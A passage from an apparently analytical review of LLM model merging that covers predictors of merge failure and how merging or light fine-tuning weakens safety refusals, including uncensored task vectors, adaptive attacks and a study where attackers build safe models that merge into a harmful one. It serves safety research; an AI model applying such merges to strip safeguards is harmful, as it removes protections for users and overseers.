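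To predict which merges fail, Cao and colleagues gave pairs of models the same inputs and measured the distance between their hidden states in the last layer. They tested this on all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists.

| Predictor | p-value: plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| Share of weights with opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.379 | 0.882 |
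| Cosine similarity of task vectors | 0.459 | 0.262 | 0.635 |
| Relative difference in size of changes | 0.098 | 0.192 | 0.834 |

Hidden-state distance was a significant predictor for every method except DARE, and the weight-based measures were not significant for any method. With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, and a p-value of 0.098 to about 0.3. The gap between the predictors is therefore smaller than it looks from the p-values. The pairs are also not independent, because they share eight models.

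The researchers also replaced the most incompatible task in one group of eight, which cut the worst loss from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. But they already knew this task had collapsed, so almost any replacement would probably have improved the worst result.

### A theorem about hidden states

Cao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between two parents' hidden states, and let D be the mean squared distance between the merged model's hidden state and that of the parent furthest from it. A hidden state contains d numbers. The paper's introduction presents

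Δ² × d/(2(d + 1))

as a floor that D can never go below. In the theorem itself, this is a ceiling: some weighted average of the parents has a D no higher than this.

A merge of two parents shows that the supposed floor on D can't be a true lower bound. If the parents' hidden states are Δ apart and average in the same way as weights, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each parent, so D is Δ²/4. When d is large, the supposed floor is about Δ²/2, which is twice as high.

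The theorem's actual floor is Δ²/4, which is easy to prove because any point must be at least Δ/2 from one of two points that are Δ apart. The floor applies to any single model, including one retrained from scratch on both tasks. A merge can't always reach it. If three parents' hidden states form an equilateral triangle with sides of length Δ, the lowest possible D is Δ²/3.

The proof of the ceiling has a gap. It assumes that the hidden state of a weighted average of models is the same weighted average of their hidden states. This is supposed to follow from linear mode connectivity, but that property, as Song and Zheng define it, only limits how far the loss rises between two models.

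The two-weight network is a counterexample if its output only has to have the same sign as its input. The parents (3, 1) and (1, 3) then make no errors, and neither does any point on the line between them, so the loss is perfectly connected. But the values inside the network do not average, because both parents multiply the input by 3 while their average, (2, 2), multiplies it by 4. Zhou and colleagues found that hidden states average approximately in several fine-tuned models, so the assumption may often be close to true, but it needs to be measured in each case.

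A more basic problem with using the theorem to explain collapse is that it assumes every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss, which rules out most of the failures it is meant to explain. A large distance between hidden states can also be harmless, because renumbering a network's units can move its hidden state a long way without changing its outputs. The correlations are better evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

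### Conflicting answers

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) is the fullest application of population genetics to model merging so far. It treats merging as sexual reproduction and failed merges as hybrids between separate species. Its main claim about merge failure is that the cause is conflicting answers, not distance between the parents' weights.

Gilestro first tested this on small image classifiers, matching their hidden units before averaging. The barriers in the table are increases in error rate.

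| How the two classifiers differ | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different random starting weights | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Same images, contradictory labels for some classes | 0.502 | 0.497 |
| Different classes, up to 6.4 times the base training | – | 0.000 |

In the second row, the parents' labels contradict each other, so no merged model could match both. As the share of contradictory classes increased, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. A copy of one parent would still have matched that parent's labels, so averaging lowered accuracy more than the contradiction made unavoidable.

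In the third row, each parent had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 overall, while the averaged model scored 0.955. Gilestro designed this test to look for a Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility between the two sets of changes but found none.

Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught two specialist models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests such as "sort this list", which doesn't give a direction. On these requests, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs, while the specialists scored 0.23 to 0.25. Specialists in unrelated skills merged without damage.

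A larger test used 39 pairs of LoRA specialists, with three random seeds for each of 13 training conditions. Some pairs learned contradictory answers to the same prompts, some learned the same answers to the same prompts, and some trained for longer on unrelated tasks. Before merging each pair, Gilestro asked both models the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. The test then measured how far the merged model fell short of using the right specialist for each task.

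Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with this loss, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For predictions on training conditions left out of the fit, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.40. Counting only confident disagreements made almost no difference. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The cosine similarity of the task vectors reflected shared training data rather than incompatibility in Gilestro's pairs. It looked like a better predictor at first, with a correlation of 0.60, but the first set contained only contradictory pairs and pairs trained for longer on unrelated tasks. The contradictory parents had seen the same prompts, which made their task vectors similar. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts but gave the same answers, the correlation fell to 0.03. Other studies of merge prediction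 may contain the same error if their conflicting models also share data.

The differences between predictors in the final set were not statistically significant. Gilestro also built strong contradictions into many of the pairs, so disagreement may be a poorer predictor for models trained for ordinary purposes. Parent models can disagree simply because one lacks the relevant knowledge, and that need not harm a merge.

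### Forced and optional merging over six generations

Gilestro also merged models repeatedly, starting three lines from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. In each of six generations, Gilestro trained every line on a public dataset for a new skill, with some further training on its earlier skills, and then applied a merging rule. By the end, every line had been trained on all six skills. The table gives their final accuracy across these skills.

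| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current line | 0.27 |

The optional rule compares the unmerged model with several candidate merges on held-out questions and keeps the best, much as a greedy soup does. Optional merging led early on, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.60 for never merging, because merging gave a line skills it hadn't learned yet. The share of rejected merges rose from 44% to 100% over the six generations. Optional merging therefore avoided the collapse but ended no better than never merging.

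Two of the six skills used conflicting answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2", for questions with two options. To see whether this conflict caused the collapse, Gilestro changed when the lines learned the two skills.

| When the conflicting skills arrived | Always merge | Never merge |
|---|---|---|
| Generations 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Generations 5 and 6 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Both populations collapsed. The second began to collapse in generation 4, before it encountered the conflicting skills, so the conflict can't have started the collapse. This result contradicts the paper's broader statement that conflicting answers broke merging every time. Gilestro concludes that conflict affects how much damage each merge does, while something that increases with each generation determines when the collapse begins. That something could be each model's total training or the number of skills it holds, which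 rose together in this experiment. Longer training usually makes task vectors larger, so their size is an obvious possible cause.

The paper's claim that merging harms offspring when skills depend on one another (epistasis) comes only from simulations, including some on NK landscapes. Gilestro calls it a hypothesis for language models and notes that nobody can yet measure how much two real skills depend on each other.

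### Parents trained for longer

If large changes cause collapse, parents that train for longer should merge worse. Researchers have reported all the possible results.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP image model on eight tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged the eight fine-tuned models at each stage. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks, with the best number of training steps in brackets.

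| Merging method | All weights trained: best | All weights trained: 2,048 steps | LoRA: best | LoRA: 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 (2,048) | 65.9 | 65.4 (128) | 60.3 |
| Task vectors added | 72.7 (256) | 69.8 | 67.0 (128) | 61.1 |
| TIES | 75.8 (256) | 73.8 | 66.9 (128) | 50.7 |
| DARE | 72.6 (256) | 69.6 | 64.7 (64) | 58.8 |

Longer training harmed every combination except the plain average of fully fine-tuned models. With all weights trained, the specialists improved from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048, so better specialists often produced worse merged models. The language model T5 showed the same pattern. A rule that stopped training once progress slowed gave merges about as good as the best ones in the table, so the advantage of shorter training doesn't come only from picking the best result afterwards.

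Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of training examples accounted for more than half of the loss. To learn these examples, a model makes specific changes that help with little else and are more likely to clash with other models' changes. More than half of the examples forgotten when the specialists were merged were among the hardest 30%. But removing even the hardest 1% from training made the merges worse, so some memorisation is useful.

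Longer task vectors can't be the whole explanation. Horoi and colleagues tuned the coefficient when adding task vectors, which could have shortened any that had grown too long. Accuracy still fell by about 3 points when all weights were trained, so the direction of the changes had probably become worse too.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect of overtraining depends on the merging method. They trained LoRA specialists in five areas from Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, and kept training them to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest loss on held-out data. By the end, plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points on average. TIES did best with overtrained specialists, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging at the usual stopping point.

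For the largest model, mathematics accuracy under plain averaging fell from 64.8% with the shortest training to 20.3% with the longest. Under TIES, accuracy rose from 60.3% with the shortest training to 66.7% with training three times the usual length. The unmerged base scored 61.6%.

This contradicts Horoi and colleagues, who found that TIES suffers most. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their larger models and higher LoRA rank, which lets the added weights make more varied changes. Horoi and colleagues did find smaller losses at higher ranks. The gains for TIES are also somewhat overstated, because they compare the usual stopping point with the best of eight training lengths on the same benchmarks.

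Gilestro merged language models that specialized in unrelated tasks. Training these specialists for 12 passes through the data instead of 1 raised the merged model's score on their tasks from 0.76 to 0.95.

These results make a universal predictor of merge failure unlikely. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the loss barrier between specialists grew steadily with training, while merging with TIES improved and plain averaging got worse. A low barrier would therefore have been a reasonable guide to whether plain averaging would work, but misleading for TIES. Cao and colleagues found that hidden-state distance predicted losses under four of the merging methods they tried, but not significantly under DARE. An overseer who uses a predictor therefore needs evidence that it works for the merging method being used.

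### How the explanations fit together

Much of the disagreement about whether weights predict merge failure may come from the range of models in each study. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, the highest score was more than two thousand times the lowest. The studies by Gilestro and by Cao and colleagues compared models with much more similar training, so the distances between their weights may have varied too little to predict much. Even after a billion tokens of training, the Japanese and biomedical pair had reached only about a third of the danger threshold. Gilestro's language-model specialists trained on far fewer tokens, so the distance between them may have been harmless only because it was small.

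This fits a bound in Song and Zheng on the barrier, which is how far averaging raises the loss above the parents' mean. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the parents, so parents that are close together can't have a high barrier unless the curvature of the loss is extreme. The bound allows a high barrier between distant parents but doesn't imply one.

Large weight changes and contradictory answers from the parent models probably cause different kinds of failure. Weight changes that are too large can destroy general ability, including the ability to write ordinary text, and a smaller merging coefficient often restores it. Contradictory answers mainly affect the prompts on which the parents disagree, and no coefficient can make the merged model match both parents on those prompts. A merged model can have both problems.

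Distance between hidden states may be a symptom of large weight changes or opposite answers rather than a separate cause of failed merges. Large weight changes tend to move hidden states further, and two models that give opposite answers usually need different hidden states in the last layer, where Cao and colleagues measured them.

An experiment could separate the explanations by training three kinds of pairs from one base:

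| Task vectors | Answers to shared prompts | Hidden states | Explanation that predicts failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | The same | Close together | Size of the changes |
| Short | Contradictory | Far apart in the last layer | Conflicting answers, or incompatible hidden states |
| Short | The same | Far apart | Incompatible hidden states |

The third pair is the hardest to make. Researchers could add a term to the training loss that pushes the two models' hidden states apart while keeping their answers fixed. The opposite term could keep the first pair's hidden states close. They would need to merge every pair with several methods and coefficients, and compare each result with the base model and the parent models. They should also score the contested prompts separately, because an average over all prompts could hide a failure on a few.

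Gilestro's 39 pairs come closest to this design, since conflict and training length vary separately across them, but they don't include changes as large as those that broke the merge of the mathematics and code models. A natural choice for the contradictory pair would be a model trained to refuse certain requests and one trained to answer them.

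## Merging a safe model with a capable one

The third premise of the argument against merging is that some models made by merging a safe model with a capable one are worse than both. As with loss barriers, only a merged model that scores below both parents on the same test supports this premise. If the parents refuse 90% and 40% of harmful requests, a merged model that refuses 20% would support it. One that refuses 60% would not, even though it is much less safe than the safer parent.

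### Merging a specialist back into its safety-trained original

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new skill can weaken its refusals. In December 2024, researchers proposed repairing this by averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. If W₀ is the safety-trained original and τ is the task vector for the new skill, the merged model is W₀ + λτ, with λ = ½ for a plain average. Varying λ from 0 to 1 moves the merged model along the straight line from the safe model to the more specialised one. Because this method uses only one task vector, it can't show whether two fine-tunings interfere.

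In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured safety along such lines in 120 merged models. They started from three safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights. To each they added either a mathematics task vector or one from a public "uncensored" version that no longer refuses. They used four merging methods and five values of λ from 0.2 to 1. They gave every merged model the same 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

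| Original model | Before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

For Qwen and Llama, the mathematics merges gave fewer harmful answers than the originals at every λ. Most of that gain is a scoring error, mainly on requests for copyrighted text, so it is safer to conclude only that adding mathematics did no visible damage to refusals. Mistral already had weaker safety training, and both task vectors made it less safe. Merging may not be the cause, because λ = 1 in plain task arithmetic gives the specialist itself, so the mathematics training alone could have done the damage. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points.

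Models that refuse equally well on a fixed list of requests can differ once an attacker adapts the prompts to each model. Under one such attack on 50 requests, the original Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 48%, while Llama's rose only from 20% to 22%. Qwen's mathematics merges reached between 28% and 38% under the same attack, lower than the original Qwen, so the weakness came from Qwen rather than from merging.

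Ma and colleagues also checked whether safety and ability depend on the same parts of the weights. When they removed the direction most closely tied to refusal from Qwen's weights, harmful answers rose from 20% to 64%, but scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test each fell by only one point. If safety and ability are this separate, averaging models can preserve both, but a developer who watches only capability scores could miss a large loss of safety.

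Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues tested the premise more directly in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. They interpolated between a task vector for a technical field and one for safety training. They report that the resulting specialist models were safer and kept their usefulness.

### Helpful, honest and harmless parents

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging models with training one model on all the data. They trained five versions each of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on pairs of better and worse answers. Three versions each learned one trait (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness), and the other two each learned helpfulness plus either honesty or harmlessness.

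The helpfulness score in the table averages eight tests, mostly of mathematics, code and knowledge. The honesty test checks for made-up facts. Salad-Bench tests responses to harmful requests, and OR-Bench tests for needless refusals. Higher scores are better on every measure. RESM is the researchers' merging method, which works on the main directions of change in each layer and filters out what it treats as noise.

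| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Mean score of the five parents | 59.3 | 54.7 | 91.1 | 38.1 |
| Plain average of their weights | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
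| Mean score of the five parents | 41.8 | 59.3 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| Plain average of their weights | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

The plain average never scores below the worst parent on any of these measures. On Llama it beats the parents' mean on all four, and on Mistral it stays within two points of the mean. But averaging reduces the gains of individual parents. The Mistral version trained only for harmlessness scored 85.4 on Salad-Bench, a gain of 7.4 points, and the merged model kept a little under half of that gain.

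Plain averaging does not beat the best data mixture, though. Yang and colleagues score each model by its average percentage gain on the three goals. On Mistral, plain averaging gained almost nothing and the data mixture gained 1.5%. On Llama, the published gains are 7.4% for plain averaging and 10.2% for the data mixture, but the second figure uses a harmlessness average that does not match the two scores it is based on. With the correct average, the gain is about 9.0%. RESM had the largest overall gain on both models, but on Llama that gain comes mainly from fewer needless refusals, and its Salad-Bench score is slightly below the original model's.

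This is a fairly easy test, because all five parent models started from a model that its developer had already safety-trained. On Llama, their Salad-Bench scores range only from 89.8 to 92.4, so they differed little in how safely they handled harmful requests.

### When the capable parent is unsafe

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. The uncensored merges in the first table show how large this effect can be. For Qwen and Llama, harmful answers rose steadily with λ towards the unsafe parent's level but did not exceed it. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting a safety task vector can also undo safety training.

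Hammoud and colleagues also propose a remedy. They generate examples of safe behaviour and of the specialist skill, then use both sets to adjust how the models are merged. The merged models did well on both safety and the specialist skill. This method takes far less computation than retraining, which counts against the fourth premise, although the developer has to generate data and repeat the adjustment for every merge.

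A capable parent can also become unsafe without anyone intending it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. Harmful answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for strong or weak conflict with the safety training, which counts against the common explanation that a few unusual, conflicting examples are responsible.

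To explain the imbalance, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive each block of weights was. For a harmful prompt, let g be the slope of the log-probability of a refusal. They calculated

sharpness = largest average of (g′d)² over all directions d of length 1

High sharpness means that a small step in the worst direction changes the response a lot. Safety training had lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. The 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

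Greater sharpness could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. Stronger evidence comes from swapping internal values between the models before and after fine-tuning, which showed that refusal changes to compliance mainly in the last layer. The signal for refusal remained after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance was stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Just starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers.

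This suggests that adding a safety task vector to such a parent might also restore its refusals, but Guo and colleagues did not merge any models. Their measure also can't detect a barrier, because a barrier requires negative curvature and (g′d)² is never negative.

The result seems to conflict with the harmless mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama. One likely reason for the difference is that the mathematics task vectors came from LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early damage, though less so with more training data. The training data and the safety training also differed.

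### Two safety fine-tunings that did not combine

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* describes a merged model that lost an ability even though both parents had learned something about safety. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical prompts for harm on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. All the merges gave the two parents equal weight.

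| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

SLERP gave almost the same result as plain averaging, because the merging software switches to a straight line when two models are this similar.

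The researchers blame the difference in length between the two task vectors. The refusal parent trained on 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000, and the refusal task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so they were not simply opposed overall. Where they would have moved a weight in opposite directions, TIES favoured the larger change, and the merged model took the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

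That explains TIES convincingly but plain averaging less well, because averaging halves both task vectors whatever their lengths. Length could still matter if half of a large change is enough to trigger refusals and half of a small change is too little to produce a grade. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples, which cut the share of large weight changes about 40-fold.

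| Model, with equal training data | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal parent | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 |

If the size of the refusal vector had been suppressing the grading ability, grading should have recovered. Instead, it got slightly worse under plain averaging and stayed near zero under TIES. Grading improved only under DARE with TIES, and that merged model lost most of its refusals. The researchers read the control as support for their explanation, while acknowledging that the retrained parent was also weaker at refusing. A cleaner test would be to merge the original parents after scaling their task vectors to the same length, which the researchers leave to future work.

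Functional conflict is at least as good an explanation. Each parent scored below 1% on the other's test. The grading parent refused fewer jailbreaks than the original model, presumably because it answers a harmful prompt with a grade. A refusal and a grade can't both be the whole answer to the same prompt. Random guesses among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so the merged model's score of 0.6% suggests it was hardly giving grades at all.

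To help separate the explanations, the researchers could also add half of the grading task vector to the original model and leave out the refusal vector. If that model still graded well, halving could not be the cause, and the refusal vector would have to be overriding the grades. If it graded poorly, halving alone would be enough to explain the loss.

The plain average scores between its parents on all three tests. When the other methods fall below both parents, the gap is less than one point, so these results don't show a valley. In the earlier *SPO* experiment with a helpful and a harmless parent, the more cautious parent also dominated the merge.

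### How safety changes along the line

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how changing the weights of four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, affected their safety. They moved the weights in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each altered model answered without a refusal phrase. The count hardly changed close to the original weights, but further away it rose almost in a single step until the model refused nothing. They call the flat region around the original weights a safety basin. Scores on general knowledge tests had no flat region and declined gradually with distance.

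They also tested models along the straight line between the weights of the base model Llama-2-7B and those of its chat version. Safety was flat near the chat model here too, so a merged model may be able to take something from another parent without losing its refusals.

A single step down in safety makes the result of averaging hard to predict from the parents' scores, even though safety never falls below the worse parent's level, as it would in a valley. If one parent refuses everything and the other refuses nothing, their average will probably be close to one extreme, and a small change in the mixing coefficient could move it to the other.

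The width of the basin in random directions is also a poor guide to how far a merge can safely move the weights. In a model with n weights, a random step's component along any one direction is typically only 1/√n of its length, or about 0.001% for 7 billion weights. A random step so barely moves the model along the few directions on which refusals seem to depend, while fine-tuning can move straight along them. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's failure rate on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. Mixing safe examples into the harmful training data kept the model inside the basin.

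Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, isolated the effect of safety training itself. They worked mainly with a small transformer trained on an artificial language, and repeated some of the analysis on Llama models. If W is the instruction-tuned model and ΔW is the change from safety training, they measured models at

W + αΔW

As α rose from 0 to 1, the model's internal values for safe and unsafe inputs kept moving further apart. With α above 1, the model trained with the weakest safety method resisted jailbreaks better and maintained its performance on safe inputs. The safety change acted mostly on unsafe inputs. In genetic terms, it showed little pleiotropy, meaning it had few effects beyond the intended one, which is what a developer would want before adding it to another model.

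Taking too long a step along a task vector can damage a model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* extended the line from a base model past its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2. That task vector contains everything the developer taught the model after pre-training, so doubling it changes much more than refusals.

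### Is a merge at least as safe as the base model?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* mainly aimed to reduce overconfidence by mixing some of the base model back into an instruction-tuned one. Because this could weaken safety training, the study also tested the mixtures on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are safer. The table also includes instruction-following scores, which come from SLERP merges.

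| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | WMDP | Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

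Safety drops very quickly when a little of the base model is mixed into the instruction-tuned one. With only 10% of the base model mixed in, Gemma keeps 98% of its instruction-following gain but only 35% of its ToxiGen gain, and Qwen keeps none of its ToxiGen gain. The flat region that Peng and colleagues found around Llama-2's refusals does not appear here, perhaps because toxicity and refusals respond differently to mixing.

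The study calls the base model a "Safety Floor". It argues that anyone can already download the base model, and that any merge with it is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The second claim assumes that no merge on the line between the two models is less safe than both of them. Averaging does not guarantee this, and the assumption fails if there is a valley in safety along that line.

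The study's own results depart slightly from the rule. All nine Qwen merges scored below both of the models being merged on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges had more hazardous knowledge than either of the models being merged, by up to 2.4 points, and so did six of the Qwen merges. The study gives no margins of error, and neighbouring merges have such similar weights that they don't count as independent evidence. Gemma's ToxiGen score is exactly 43.2 for the base model and the first three merges, so the test may be unable to measure anything worse.

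The rise in hazardous knowledge probably reflects a general rise in knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best Gemma merge scored 44.3, compared with 42.4 for the base model and 39.8 for the instruction-tuned model. The same averaging therefore seems to have raised both scores, which is an improvement for subjects like history but a safety problem for subjects like pathogens.

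A larger problem is that harm takes both willingness and ability. Suppose a base model is willing to answer 90% of harmful requests but can give useful help with only 20%, while the instruction-tuned model is willing to answer 10% and able to help with 80%. (These numbers are invented.) If willingness and ability are independent, then

base model: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of requests get useful help

instruction-tuned model: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

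midpoint, if both traits average exactly: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The midpoint is more dangerous than either end, even though neither trait dips or rises unexpectedly. As with the biological traits Bank describes, effects can be additive for each trait but interact in an outcome that depends on those traits. The Gemma merges partly fit this pattern. At the midpoint, the merged model scores no better than the base model on ToxiGen but follows instructions more than twice as well.

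Mixing caused no large rise in toxicity or hazardous knowledge compared with the base model, so a weaker version of the study's claim holds up. The study advises developers to test any merge thoroughly before using it.

### Sorting the failures

Each possible cause of a failed safety merge predicts something different, so a developer can often tell them apart.

| Cause | What would identify it | Where the evidence points to it |
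|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Safety returns when the safety change regains its full size | Mistral's harmlessness gain; probably the ToxiGen losses |
| Unequal size | The lost ability returns when the task vectors have equal lengths | Harm grading under TIES, in part |
| Unsafe parent | The capable parent fails the same safety test alone | Uncensored merges; the misalignment that Hammoud and colleagues found |
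| Functional conflict | The parents give incompatible answers to the same prompts | Harm grading and refusal |
| True valley | The merged model is clearly worse than both parents on one test | Small dips between base and instruction-tuned models; parents built to fail |

In the clearest example of safe models merging into an unsafe one, researchers created the effect deliberately. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that are individually safe but produce a merged model with a harmful response rate of up to 85.4%. This isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

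Larger models may have a different weakness. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three merging methods, and reports that merging for alignment can degrade the text a model writes even when its overall scores improve. If both parents wrote normal text, a merged model that doesn't would be in a valley for text quality. But some of these merges moved the weights past the parents instead of between them, and moves that are too large are known to damage models even when there is no valley.

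The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Plain averages of safe and capable models have kept much of both qualities, and most of the losses have a simpler cause than a valley. The premise could still be true of particular pairs. For example, Zhu and colleagues found more interaction between code and safety than between code and mathematics, but they did not test refusals. If the capable parent has learned to answer the requests that the safe parent refuses, no merge can match both parents, whether or not there is a valley between them.

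## Combining outputs instead of weights

A developer who wants one model's refusals and another model's skills can combine the models' outputs instead of merging their weights. Each model in an output ensemble keeps the weights it had after training, so high loss at points between the models' weights doesn't affect the ensemble. The models also don't need a shared base model or matching hidden units.

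### Ensemble error and disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that an average of several predictions is never worse than the average member, and that the gain equals the members' disagreement. Suppose the right answer is a number y, network i predicts vᵢ, and the mean prediction is m. Each network's error has two parts:

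vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − m)² + 2(vᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaged over the networks, the middle term vanishes, because differences from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

ensemble error = mean member error − disagreement

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the predictions from their own mean.

If two networks predict 2 and 6 and the right answer is 5, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean prediction is 4, and each network is 2 away from it, so their disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from that prediction, is 4. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 5 − 4 = 1, which matches (4 − 5)².

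Under this formula, the ensemble can still have a higher error than its best member. If the right answer were 6, the second network would have no error and the ensemble would have an error of 4. Krogh and Vedelsby also point out that one can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. If the members disagree a lot, their average error must be high. But they may all be making the same mistake, so low disagreement doesn't show that their error is low.

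Averaging models' predictions is guaranteed to give a loss no higher than the models' average loss if the loss is convex in the predictions. Squared error is convex in the predictions, and log-loss is convex in the probability given to the right answer. Weight averaging has no such guarantee, because the loss is generally not convex in the weights. Majority voting doesn't have one either. If three models answer three yes/no questions and each gets only one right, a different one for each model, the majority is wrong on all three.

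### Averaging, voting, vetoes and routing

An average can be unsafe even when the guarantee holds. Suppose one model answers 1% of harmful requests and another answers 61%. Averaging their probabilities for whole answers is the same as picking one of the two models at random, so the ensemble answers 31%. This meets the guarantee because it is no worse than the mean, but it is 31 times the safer model's rate.

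The table compares averaging with other rules for three invented models. Two are safe but weak. Each answers 1% of harmful requests, solves 40% of ordinary tasks and wrongly refuses 5% of them. The third is capable but unsafe. It answers 61% of harmful requests, solves 80% of ordinary tasks and refuses none of them. The calculation assumes the models fail independently.

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary tasks solved |
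|---|---|---|
| Average the three models | 21% | 53% |
| Majority vote | 1.2% | 54% |
| All three must give the same right answer, or all agree to a harmful request | 0.006% | 13% |
| The able model answers unless any model refuses | 0.006% | 72% |
| Routing without mistakes: harmful requests to a safe model, others to the able one | 1% | 80% |
| Routing with 10% of requests sent to the wrong kind of model | 7% | 76% |

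Most of the models here are safe but weak, so a majority vote produces safe but weak answers. Requiring every model to agree on the answer is very safe but makes the system nearly useless. Giving the models a veto over whether to answer at all works much better, because the weak models only have to recognise a harmful request, not solve the task.

Unlike averaging, a veto is also guaranteed to let through no more harmful requests than the safest member would answer alone. How much better it does depends on how independently the models fail. If both safe models fail on the same 1% of harmful requests, the share that gets through rises a hundredfold, to 0.6%. The drawback is that the models' wrongful refusals add up, here to almost 10% of ordinary tasks.

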